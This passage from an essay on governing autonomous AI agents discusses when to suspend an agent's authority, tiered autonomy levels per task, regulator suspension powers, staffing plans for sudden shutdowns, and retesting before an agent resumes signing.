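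Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen. These include a missed hard stop, a serious injury that a competent professional would have prevented, the loss of a data source the agent needs, and an untested update to the model. Missing logs should also stop the agent, because without them nobody can audit what it signed.

A deployer can suspend an agent's authority for some tasks and keep it for others. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy and assigns one to each combination of task and action, not to the system as a whole. At the third level, the AI prepares an order and a human authorises it. At the fourth, it acts within set limits without approval for each case. The deployer keeps an "autonomy safety case", a document that links each permission to the evidence for it and the risks that remain. If that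 evidence no longer holds, the deployer can move the task down a level. A clinic that found errors in the AI's renewals of blood thinners could require a doctor's approval for those and let the AI continue with other renewals. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still need to test whether the scheme is workable and how it affects care.

Hospitals can immediately suspend a doctor's permission to operate if patients are in imminent danger, and hold a hearing afterwards. The delay before the hearing can damage the doctor's career, so hospitals have reason to hesitate. An AI agent has no career to damage, so it is easier to suspend it first and investigate later. Suspending an agent still hurts the company and the patients who were relying on the service.

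Suspending an agent can become impractical when people have to take over its work. If an agent handles 5,000 cases a week and each would take a person 15 minutes, switching it off creates 1,250 hours of work a week. A deployer with only enough staff for escalated cases could not absorb that. The Cicero Institute bill sensibly requires companies to plan for continuing patients' care if a service winds down. A deployer needs a similar plan for a sudden stop, including which cases can wait and who will take the rest.

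The people who profit from an agent should not be the only ones who can suspend it. The deployer can usually act fastest, but a regulator needs its own authority to suspend the agent and direct access to the audit results. Under the August version of the Cicero bill, a state official makes the final decision on suspending a company's licence, with advice from the board. Suspending one company's licence would therefore be easier than restricting the scope of all licensed AI.

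Before the agent resumes signing, the deployer should find the cause and test the repair on new cases, because a developer can easily fix the errors that led to the suspension and leave similar ones in place. For the accounting firm, ruling out a 1% error rate would again take 299 returns without a mistake. This time, accountants would check each return before filing it, so no client would have to rely on the agent's work during the test.
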